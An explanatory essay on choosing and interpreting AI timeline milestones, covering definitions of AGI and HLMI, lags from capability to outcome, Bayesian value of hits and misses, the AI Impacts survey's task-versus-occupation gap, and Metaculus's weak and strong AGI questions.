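# Choosing AI milestones to forecast, and what each choice tests

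## What a timeline forecast predicts and what it can test

An AI timeline forecast gives probabilities for when a stated event in the development or use of artificial intelligence, called the milestone, will happen. The milestone may be a score on a test, a job that companies hand over to software, or a rate of economic growth. The forecast is a probability distribution, such as 10% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2035, 80% by the end of 2060, and the remaining 20% for later or never. People usually quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. A median of 2035 therefore means the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to happen by the end of 2035 as later or never, not that they expect it in that year.

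Such dates come from surveys of researchers, forecasting websites, bets and mathematical models, and they differ by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement to forecasters dating different events. They add that plenty of disagreement remains when forecasters use the same definition and have the same information. To tell these two kinds of disagreement apart, we need to know exactly which event each person has dated.

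### Could a clairvoyant answer the question?

A milestone's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether and when it has happened. Decision analysts, who study how to choose under uncertainty, check such rules with the clarity test, also called the clairvoyance test. Ronald Howard described it in *Decision Analysis* (1988) as a way of making sure that people know what they are talking about. A question passes if someone who knew every fact about the future, including every published number, could answer it without making any judgement calls. "Will AI be as clever as people by 2035?" fails because that person would have to ask what "clever" means and which people are meant. An example that passes is "Will a named organisation publish a score of at least 90% on a named test by 31 December 2030, under stated limits on tools and cost?"

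*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) explains why "human-level" fails too. People differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools. There is no agreed list of tasks, no agreed way to combine scores on them, and no fixed budget of time or money. The paper concludes that the phrase cannot ground a theoretical definition. A forecaster doesn't need a theoretical definition, so she can pick a comparison group, a task list and a budget, and accept that someone else would have picked differently.

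Sarma and colleagues point out, however, that forecasting platforms have to write criteria someone can verify, which narrows the event and makes it easier to reach. They think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. An alternative is to name a panel of judges in advance. The clairvoyant can then answer because she knows how the panel will vote, but the forecast becomes partly a prediction of that vote.

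### One name, many events

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) breaks this into two requirements, valuable work and autonomy. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares OpenAI's wording with Google DeepMind's, which refers to "most cognitive tasks", paid or unpaid. The One Useful Thing newsletter post *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* sets the standard as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. Even by this standard, which leaves out most actual jobs, the post concludes that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" qualifies.

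In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare AI with a well-educated adult, using tests from human psychometrics. They divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and define AGI as a score of 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with GPT-5 receiving zero for storing new long-term memories. They say their definition concerns human-level AI rather than "economy-level" AI, and that the score does not directly predict automation. Companies could therefore use an AI to replace a good deal of office work even if weak hearing and memory kept its score well below 100%.

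These differences are large enough that people reach opposite verdicts on the same systems. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks language models were already AGI by 2023, while Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, says today's machines do not qualify because a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data.

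More evidence about what the systems can do may not settle this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the dispute over a 2023 claim that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI, in which people largely agreed on what the model did but argued over whether it counted.

Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky originally defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters often make this measurable by using either a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive labour. Either event could happen without the other.

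Even careful reviewers slip between definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from expert surveys, and the RAND review's summary defines it as machines outperforming people at every task. A later chapter has machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person, which is an older survey's wording. (Language models drafted most of the review's text and RAND's researchers checked it, so its definitions are worth comparing with the original surveys.)

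### From a capability to a changed world

Most of these milestones are one of three kinds. A capability milestone depends on what a system can do when tested, a deployment milestone depends on what people use AI for, and an outcome milestone depends on a change in the world, such as in growth or employment. An AI that matches lawyers at drafting contracts in a test has reached a capability milestone. If law firms used it to draft most of their contracts, that would be a deployment milestone, and if the price of legal work halved, that would be an outcome milestone.

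The date of an outcome is then the date of the capability plus the lags that follow it:

$$T_{\text{outcome}} = T_{\text{capability}} + L_{\text{deployment}} + L_{\text{outcome}}$$

Here $L_{\text{deployment}}$ is the time from the capability to its wide use, and $L_{\text{outcome}}$ is the time from wide use to the measured change. A very late milestone, such as a thousandfold rise in world energy use, requires further terms for building the power plants and whatever consumes the power. The formula is a simplification, because some economic effects of AI arrive before the capability does, as when companies build data centres in anticipation of it.

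Two people can agree about $T_{\text{capability}}$ and still give dates far apart. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both may be right. Studies they cite on the electrification of American factories found a lag of two to four decades between first adoption and productivity gains across the sector. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. The comparison is a bit uneven, since a count of users measures early deployment and the electrification figure measures an outcome. ChatGPT's growth is good evidence that software spreads quickly, but much weaker evidence that firms reorganise quickly around it.

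In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gave the lag between two AI milestones its own probability distribution. The first milestone is AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the second is AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes profitable and could make them within a year if they made them a priority. His simulations gave a median lag of 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. Both milestones concern what AI *could* do, and the model leaves out delays in deployment. Davidson considered measuring the interval by economic growth instead, but noted that bottlenecks might slow growth while capabilities advanced rapidly.

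In his model, the lag also tends to be short if AGI arrives early. If AGI is easy to build, it needs less "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms), which limits how much more is needed to go from partial to full automation. Developers could also get much of that increase quickly by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to one training run.

This dependence matters when someone tries to read a lag off two published medians. The temptation is strong: one survey of AI researchers gave 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which looks like a forecast of 69 years in between. It needn't be. Suppose that a forecaster considers three scenarios equally likely, and that she may connect the capability and outcome dates in either of two ways (all of the dates are invented):

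| Scenario | Capability | Outcome, version A | Lag, version A | Outcome, version B | Lag, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2030 | 2032 | 2 years | 2032 | 2 years |
| Middle | 2035 | 2060 | 25 years | 2052 | 17 years |
| Late | 2050 | 2052 | 2 years | 2060 | 10 years |
| Median | 2035 | 2052 | 2 years | 2052 | 10 years |

The median dates are 2035 and 2052 in both versions, 17 years apart, but the median lag is 2 years in version A and 10 in version B. Each date's distribution is also the same in both versions, so publishing both distributions in full would not reveal the median lag. The forecaster has to say which outcome date goes with which capability date, or forecast the lag directly. The difference between the mean dates does equal the mean lag (about 9.7 years in both versions), but a forecaster who gives any probability to "never" has no finite mean date.

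### What a hit or a miss is worth

Suppose now that the deadline for a milestone has passed and everyone agrees on whether it happened. How much should that change anyone's mind? Bayes' rule gives the answer. For two rival hypotheses, fast automation ($F$) and slow automation ($S$), and an observation $E$:

$$\frac{P(F\mid E)}{P(S\mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E\mid F)}{P(E\mid S)}$$

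The odds after the observation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the observation is under one hypothesis as under the other. If the ratio is 1, the observation leaves the odds between $F$ and $S$ unchanged. The further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the better the observation distinguishes between them.

Here, "fast automation" means that AI can do nearly all cognitive work by 2032, and "slow automation" means that it can do only a small part of that work by then. The software milestone is met if an AI system completes a month-long programming project unaided by the end of 2028. The growth milestone is met if the world economy grows by more than 10% in any year through 2035. Both milestones and the probabilities below are invented for illustration.

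| | Software test | Growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hit if automation is fast | 95% | 20% |
| Chance of a hit if automation is slow | 60% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio of a hit, fast to slow | 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6 | 0.20 / 0.01 = 20 |
| Likelihood ratio of a miss, fast to slow | 0.05 / 0.40 ≈ 0.13 | 0.80 / 0.99 ≈ 0.81 |
| Belief in fast automation after a hit, starting from 50% | 61% | 95% |
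| Belief in fast automation after a miss, starting from 50% | 11% | 45% |

A miss on the software test is more informative than a hit. Both hypotheses make a hit likely, so a hit raises a neutral observer's probability for the fast view only from 50% to 61%. A miss would be unlikely if the fast view were right, so it would lower that probability to 11%. For the growth milestone, a hit is more informative. Hardly anyone who believes in slow automation expects 10% growth, so a hit would nearly settle the matter. A miss is likely under either view and would lower the probability of the fast view by five percentage points.

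Before either deadline, the neutral observer expects the software test to succeed (78%) and the growth milestone to fail (about 90%). These are the most likely results, but she would also learn least from them. It would be a mistake for believers in fast automation to treat the software result as vindication, or for sceptics to treat the missing growth that way. She can combine the results by multiplying the two ratios only if the results are independent under each hypothesis. They may not be, because a shortage of chips, for example, could easily cause both to fail.

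Comparing hypotheses this way requires a probability for the event under each one, preferably recorded before the deadline. A median date alone doesn't provide these probabilities. If the probabilities are close, one event does little to distinguish the hypotheses. For example, if one forecaster said 70% and another said 60%, the event happening favours the first by a ratio of less than 1.2.

### A miss has more than one possible cause

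Why would a believer in fast automation give the growth milestone only 20%? Because capable AI is one condition among several. Suppose she also thinks that:

- businesses and governments will adopt the AI widely enough (70%)
- shortages of power, materials and factories will not hold output back (60%)
- regulation will not block the main uses (70%)
- the official statistics will register the extra output (70%)

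If we treat these as independent, their product is about 0.21, close to the 20% in the table. The milestone tests all the claims together, so a miss shows only that at least one of them was false. Pierre Duhem made the same point about physics experiments more than a century ago.

A forecaster who is completely certain of fast automation will respond to a missed forecast by doubting her other assumptions more. Her probability that adoption was too narrow rises from 30% to about 38%, and her probability that physical shortages got in the way rises from 40% to about 50%. This is a legitimate update, but it becomes an excuse if she first mentions adoption after the deadline. If she writes down all four percentages beforehand, others can check each one, for example by looking at how many firms adopted the AI.

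A hit is less ambiguous than a miss because it supports every claim the forecast combines, unless the event happened for some other reason. For example, the world economy could grow by 10% without AI while recovering from a collapse. Resolution criteria can exclude that case by requiring output to exceed its previous peak.

Capability milestones also have some of these extra conditions, but fewer. Somebody has to run the test and pay for the computing, and the test has to measure what its name suggests. If the test problems have leaked into a model's training data, which Sarma and colleagues say has happened with widely used tests, a system that cannot do the work could still meet the software milestone.

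## All tasks or all occupations: one survey, two dates

The dates 2047 and 2116 come from a series of surveys that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each survey went to researchers who had published at leading machine-learning venues. Among other things, it asked some of them when machines would outperform people at all tasks, and others when machines would outperform people in all occupations. In every round, the date for occupations was more than half a century later than the date for tasks, even though the two questions look nearly equivalent.

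### The two definitions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, includes both wordings. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore any task where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that human science continues "without major negative disruption".

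Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The same instructions about juries and feasibility apply.

Neither definition passes the clarity test. A clairvoyant would have to decide how finely to divide work into tasks, which human workers to use for comparison, and how much time and money "could be built" allows. Both milestones concern feasibility, so either could be reached without anyone building the machines. One task that machines can't do is enough to rule out HLMI, so 2047 could pass without it even if machines do almost all the work. The dates are good evidence of what researchers believed in a given year, but probably nobody will be able to mark them right or wrong.

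In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took the survey, about 15% of those AI Impacts contacted. Among the respondents, 1,714 answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. These were different people, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which reproduces the results page. AI Impacts assigns respondents to questions at random, according to the *FAQ* on its methods, so the two groups should hold similar views. Because nobody gave both dates, no respondent forecast the 69-year lag between them.

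### From three answers to one date

Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of the milestone within three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three answers. It then averaged the curves year by year. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that researcher $i$ gives to the milestone by year $t$, the pooled probability is

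$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

and the published date is the year in which $\bar F(t)$ reaches 50%. This need not be the typical researcher's date. If three researchers give 90%, 40% and 20% for HLMI by 2050, the pooled date is 2050, although two of the three think it less likely than not by then.

| Survey taken | Respondents | All tasks (HLMI), 50% | All occupations (FAOL), 50% | Difference |
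|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some of these numbers differ slightly from other published figures. AI Impacts first reported 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, then 2060 after changing its code and data cleaning. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original paper on the 2016 survey, gave 122 years for occupations, which would be 2138.

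The 2024 figures come second-hand from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), because a search did not find AI Impacts' own paper, published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and dropped the people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it recruits from. The answers were 21 months old on publication, so the 2042 date may not reflect what researchers think now.

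The size of the gap depends heavily on which probability we look at. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the original method on the 2023 data and reported the 20% and 80% dates too. Here they are with the 10% and 50% dates from the paper:

| Pooled probability (2023) | All tasks | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
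| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

The occupation curve is very flat because opinion about occupations is polarised. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100 the answers form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. Suppose 48 of 100 researchers are sure of full automation by 2100 and 52 are sure it won't have happened. The pooled probability is 48%, so the pooled date falls after 2100. If three of the 52 change their minds, the date moves to 2100 or earlier, possibly much earlier. This probably partly explains why the occupation date moved 48 years between 2022 and 2023 while the task date moved 13.

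It is therefore safer to compare the probabilities for a given year. The researchers asked about tasks gave, on average, slightly more than a 50% chance that their milestone would be reached by about 2050, and those asked about occupations gave about 20%.

### Why the dates are hard to reconcile

Suppose an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. Let $T_k$ be the date when machines can do task $k$ better and more cheaply than people. HLMI requires every task, so its date is that of the slowest one. An occupation $j$, made up of the tasks in the set $B_j$, becomes automatable when the slowest task in its own bundle does:

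$$T_j = \max_{k \in B_j} T_k \;\le\; \max_{\text{all } k} T_k = T_{\text{HLMI}}$$

This holds for every occupation, including the last to be automated, so FAOL cannot come after HLMI. FAOL should therefore be at least as probable as HLMI by any given year, but in the survey's forecasts it is less than half as probable by 2050.

One could reply that a job is more than its tasks. A lawyer also has to decide which task to do next, remember what a client said last month and notice when two pieces of work conflict. If we count these activities as tasks, the inequality still holds. If we don't, the last job could become automatable somewhat later than HLMI, but a delay of decades is hard to picture, because machines that have reached HLMI would be better than people at engineering, organising work and AI research. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) asks whether respondents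 really expect such machines to do the AI research for two human generations before the last job becomes automatable.

### What could account for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know. They suggest several possibilities, most of them in the preprint's fuller discussion (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Other parts of the survey allow a rough check of some of them.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the question fixes the years or the probabilities. For HLMI in 2023, the pooled date was 34 years away among people given fixed years and 17 years away among those given fixed probabilities. But AI Impacts used both formats for both milestones, and the gap between tasks and occupations appears in each. With fixed probabilities, Adamczewski reports, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for all tasks and 70 years for all occupations. With fixed years, the median chance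 of the milestone within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. These are raw answers, so curve-fitting and averaging did not create the gap either.

Only the HLMI question came with the instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Perhaps the people asked about occupations were allowing for wars and collapses. For this to explain the whole gap, they would have to think such a disruption very likely. If HLMI implies FAOL, and HLMI has at least a 50% chance by 2051 without a disruption, then FAOL can have a chance as low as 20% only if the probability of a disruption is at least 60%:

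$$0.20 \ge (1-d)\times 0.50 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \ge 0.60$$

That seems far too high for a typical AI researcher, though a smaller $d$ could account for part of the difference.

Another suggestion is that people think of manual work when they hear "occupation" and of mental work when they hear "task". The survey also covered 39 specific tasks, including physically installing the electrical wiring in a new home. The pooled date for that was 17 years away, or 2040, earlier than the date for HLMI. This is only one manual task, but it makes it hard to believe that slow progress in robotics explains a delay until 2116. AI Impacts also asked the occupation group to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, who do a good deal of manual work,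 came third with 56.

Respondents may also have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instruction not to. The word "automation" is easy to read this way, and at least one set of professional reviewers made this mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe the FAOL estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If many respondents read it the same way, the occupation date includes a deployment lag and the two dates no longer conflict. We can't tell from the survey how many did.

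The remaining candidate explanation is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named one of the last occupations to be automated and gave a date for that too. Respondents asked about HLMI did not have to name the hardest task. The FAOL group therefore reached the main question having already dated a hard case, and to be consistent, they could not give an earlier date for FAOL.

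I find this explanation the most convincing of the set.

The date for HLMI seems to reflect typical tasks rather than the slowest ones. The 39 specific tasks included solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The pooled date for that task was 27 years away, three years after the date for machines that do *every* task better than people. An earlier survey also suggests this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that used the looser phrase "every or almost every task", which should have produced an earlier date. The 50% date was 2060, almost the same as AI Impacts found in 2016 and 2022 with the strict wording.

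This doesn't make 2116 the better forecast. Computer and mathematical work is the respondents' own field, and people may overrate how hard their own jobs are to automate. If they do, the write-in question pushes the date too late. An experiment could test whether the order matters by giving some people the FAOL question without the examples and others the HLMI question after a list of hard tasks. In the 2023 survey, the examples always came with the occupation question, so its data cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the order.

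Adamczewski pools the two groups and takes the median of the individual curves instead of their mean, which gives a 50% date of 2073. This is a sensible way to average out the effect of wording if the two questions describe the same event, but if they describe different events, 2073 is the date of neither. He has only moderate confidence in combining the questions, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He also found that the task date has been reported far more widely than the occupation date, so most readers have seen only the earlier date.

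### Five thresholds, one group of people

Another way to study the effect of a definition is to ask the same people about different versions of it. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, did this at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked when AI could do a given share of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at or above the level of a typical human. In some questions, many separate systems could share the work ("narrow"), and in others a single system had to do it all ("broad").

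| Share of paid tasks | Median wait for a 50% chance | Approximate year | Respondents who implied "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, narrow | 10 years | 2028 | 5 |
| 90%, narrow | 25 years | 2043 | 6 |
| 90%, broad | 32.5 years | 2050 | 8 |
| 99%, narrow | 50 years | 2068 | 15 |
| 99%, broad | 50 years | 2068 | 15 |

For narrow systems, going from 90% to 99% of tasks doubles the predicted wait from 25 years to 50. These researchers evidently expected the last few tasks to take a long time, and they said so when the question made them consider those tasks separately. Their date for 99% of tasks is later than the 2061 date that AI Impacts obtained in 2016 for all tasks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues required only typical human performance and set no condition on cost. The comparison is loose, since the samples differ and attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates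 than the others. The questions also came in ascending order, which may have encouraged people to space out their answers.

Asking for separate dates for 50%, 90% and 99% of tasks also shows how much of a forecaster's timeline is due to the hardest tasks. If AI does half of all paid tasks by 2028 and then stalls, readers can check her forecasts against both the progress and the stall much sooner than they could check a single date for "every task".

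### A median with a condition attached

The most recent large expert figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

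- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks
- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. They also gave the year in which they expected this, assuming that it happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 under the same assumption. Superforecasters also gave a probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

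It would be wrong to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% of cases in which the panel does not agree before 2100. To put them back, we multiply by 0.8:

$$P(\text{agreement by } 2050) = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$$

In the same way, the 25% chance by 2039 becomes 20%, and the 75% chance by 2065 becomes 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$, halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation gives a date of about 2057. This is approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians across the panel, and the expert who gave the median answer to one part may not have given the median answer to the other.

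The panelists were also forecasting their own vote. That vote could come years after the system arrives if experts are slow to accept the evidence, or before it arrives if they are easily impressed. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will argue about it until 2040 should answer 2040.

The experts' overall date for this AGI, about 2057, is 15 years later than the 2042 that AI researchers gave for HLMI, even though the experts answered more than a year later, after further progress. The definitions alone would lead us to expect the reverse order, because this AGI is an easier target on most points. It excludes physical work, permits failure on a tenth of the tasks and may cost five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI must be cheaper than a person. Only the comparison with a 90th-percentile professional is clearly stricter. The definitions are not the only difference between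 the forecasts, because the panel includes many people who are not AI researchers and was forecasting its own agreement.

There is some evidence that the panel's dates are too late. In the same round, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take humans up to 3.4 hours. The evaluation organisation METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little and superforecasters even less. Both results concern what AI can do within a year or two, so they are stronger evidence about the 25% date of 2039 than about how long the last tasks will take.

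## Metaculus's two questions on general AI

The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions that define general AI by a few named tests, which avoids the vagueness of "every task". Anyone can enter a probability distribution and revise it later, and Metaculus combines the entries into a community forecast. More than 1,700 people have forecast each question since 2020. Both questions are still open, although current models can almost certainly pass some of the tests.

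### The weak question

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier milestone, often called weak AGI. An early version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the term AGI without the "weak". Its author noted that expert surveys disagreed widely and wanted a definition closer to established benchmarks. A single piece of software has to do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

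- reliably pass a Turing test hard enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, a medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation
- score at least 90% on a robust form of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
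- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms, in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play

The system must also be "unified", so a team can't just combine four specialist programs. It should be able to explain its exam answers, for example, or describe what it sees in the game.

Current models have almost certainly met the exam criterion. The required SAT score was only 600 out of 800 in 2016, and Todd puts the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 94% by September 2026. The original wording also required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT papers. Metaculus has since dropped that condition, which outsiders could hardly have checked for a model trained on much of the web.

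The Winograd criterion, whose test sets are still available, is probably met too, but the evidence is indirect. *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, thinks models such as GPT-4.5 have met all but one of the weak criteria, including the Turing test. The site labels the article as AI-generated, so it's poor evidence for these claims.

The Turing test is harder to judge because the Loebner Prize, the contest it relies on, no longer runs. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) notes that the organisers last held it in 2019, in a very different format. The post rates this criterion as the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the AI fail. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) attracted five forecasters and closed as "ambiguous" about a month after it opened.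 The site's administrators have said that they read the weak criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, so fooling casual users in a short chat would not be enough.

No one seems to have published a demonstration for *Montezuma's Revenge*. The game still works, so anyone with an emulator could run the test. Metaculus's *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which sets a stricter limit of 30 minutes, was still open in November 2025. Language models have finished other games. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, but that game waits for the player to choose a move, whereas *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps.

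It's also unclear what "learn" means for a model already trained on guides to the game. The original SAT criterion limited the training data, but the game criterion never did.

Of the criteria, *Montezuma's Revenge* is therefore the clearest reason the weak question is still open. The Turing test may be another, depending on which evidence the administrators would accept.

### The strong question

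Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a higher bar, because it can include tasks that only *some* humans can do. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves much of the March 2026 wording, and Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* has an earlier version in full.

| Criterion | Met by autumn 2026? | Is the test still usable? |
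|---|---|---|
| Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No accepted demonstration | Yes, but someone has to organise it and Metaculus has to approve the design |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions | No known demonstration | Yes; the assembly guides survive in a web archive |
| Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | Almost certainly | Yes |
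| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt | Plausibly, but unconfirmed | Yes, though developers seldom report scores on it |

The same rule about a unified system applies.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU in 2024, just short of the threshold, and models have improved a lot since. The earlier wording also required at least 75% in each subject, so a single subject with many errors in its answer key could have delayed the question's resolution. Metaculus had removed this requirement by March 2026.

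The last reported APPS score for a well-known model, GPT-4's 22%, is much less helpful. Models have improved so much at programming since then that 90% is plausible, but "strict accuracy" requires a program to pass every test case, so errors in the test cases could keep scores below 90%.

This leaves the Turing test and the robot. Forecasts for a similar Turing test suggest which matters more. In October 2025, the median in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029, while the strong question's median was June 2033. A system has to meet all the strong question's criteria, so a consistent forecaster's median for that question can't be earlier than her median for the Turing test. The extra four years must come from something other than the Turing test, and the robot is the obvious candidate. The comparison is rough, because only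 175 people had forecast the Turing test, against about 1,800 for the strong question. Still, the model Ferrari is the only criterion that requires a machine to handle small physical parts, and it is probably the main reason forecasters expect the strong question to resolve later.

### How the dates moved

The median forecast for the strong question moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written after GPT-4 appeared. A copy of the Metaculus page stored in February 2025 shows 4 April 2030. After that, the date moved later for a while.

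Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records that the Metaculus median for the weak question was 18 October 2025 when the market opened. By the end of August 2025 the median had moved to April 2027, and 18 October passed without a result.

| Forecast as of | Weak median | Time left | Strong median | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1.6 years | July 2032 | 6.9 years |
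| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 years | June 2033 | 7.6 years |
| March 2026 | no figure | | September 2032 | 6.5 years |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 2.1 years | October 2032 | 6.2 years |
| Late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 0.9 years | 8 November 2030 | 4.0 years |

In the 11 months from August 2025 to July 2026, the weak median moved 16 months later. Most of that could be the passage of time, because if a forecaster thinks the chance of success is the same every month, her median always stays the same distance ahead. But the distance grew from 1.6 years to 2.1, while AI was improving faster than most forecasters expected. On FrontierMath, for instance, Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and the best model reached 40% a year early.

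The latest figures from Metaculus reverse this. In about three months, the weak median came almost a year closer and the strong one about two years closer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that time. The strong date had stayed in 2032 or 2033 for about a year, so this is a large change, but one set of figures can't show whether it will last.

The amendments make the strong question's history slightly harder to interpret. Forecasts made in early 2025 were for an event that required 75% in every MMLU subject, a requirement that no longer applied in October 2026. This change can't explain why the median moved later during 2025, because removing a requirement should make the date earlier, if it changes anything.

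### Doubt about AI, or doubt about the test?

A late date may mean that forecasters doubt the AI. They may also doubt that anyone will run the tests, or that Metaculus will accept the results. The median alone can't separate these. Suppose a forecaster in July 2026 was certain that an existing model could meet every weak criterion. If she thought there was a 28% chance each year that someone would publish the results and Metaculus would accept them, her median would still have been August 2028:

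$$1-(1-0.28)^{2.1} \approx 0.50$$

Comments help a little here, although commenters may not be typical. On the Manifold market about weak AGI, one person bet "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified-system rule. Another declined to bet because the result depended on agreement among industry experts, who might be biased.

All of these doubts appeared in a 2025 online poll on "AGI by 2028" that used the weak question's criteria. One participant doubted AI's abilities, saying that models were not generalising. Another leaned towards yes, found the criteria extremely weak, and said that most of the remaining uncertainty came from possibly misunderstanding them. A third would have bet that existing models could match the median human on the Turing test with less than $100,000 of extra training, in which case the obstacle was finding someone to pay for it.

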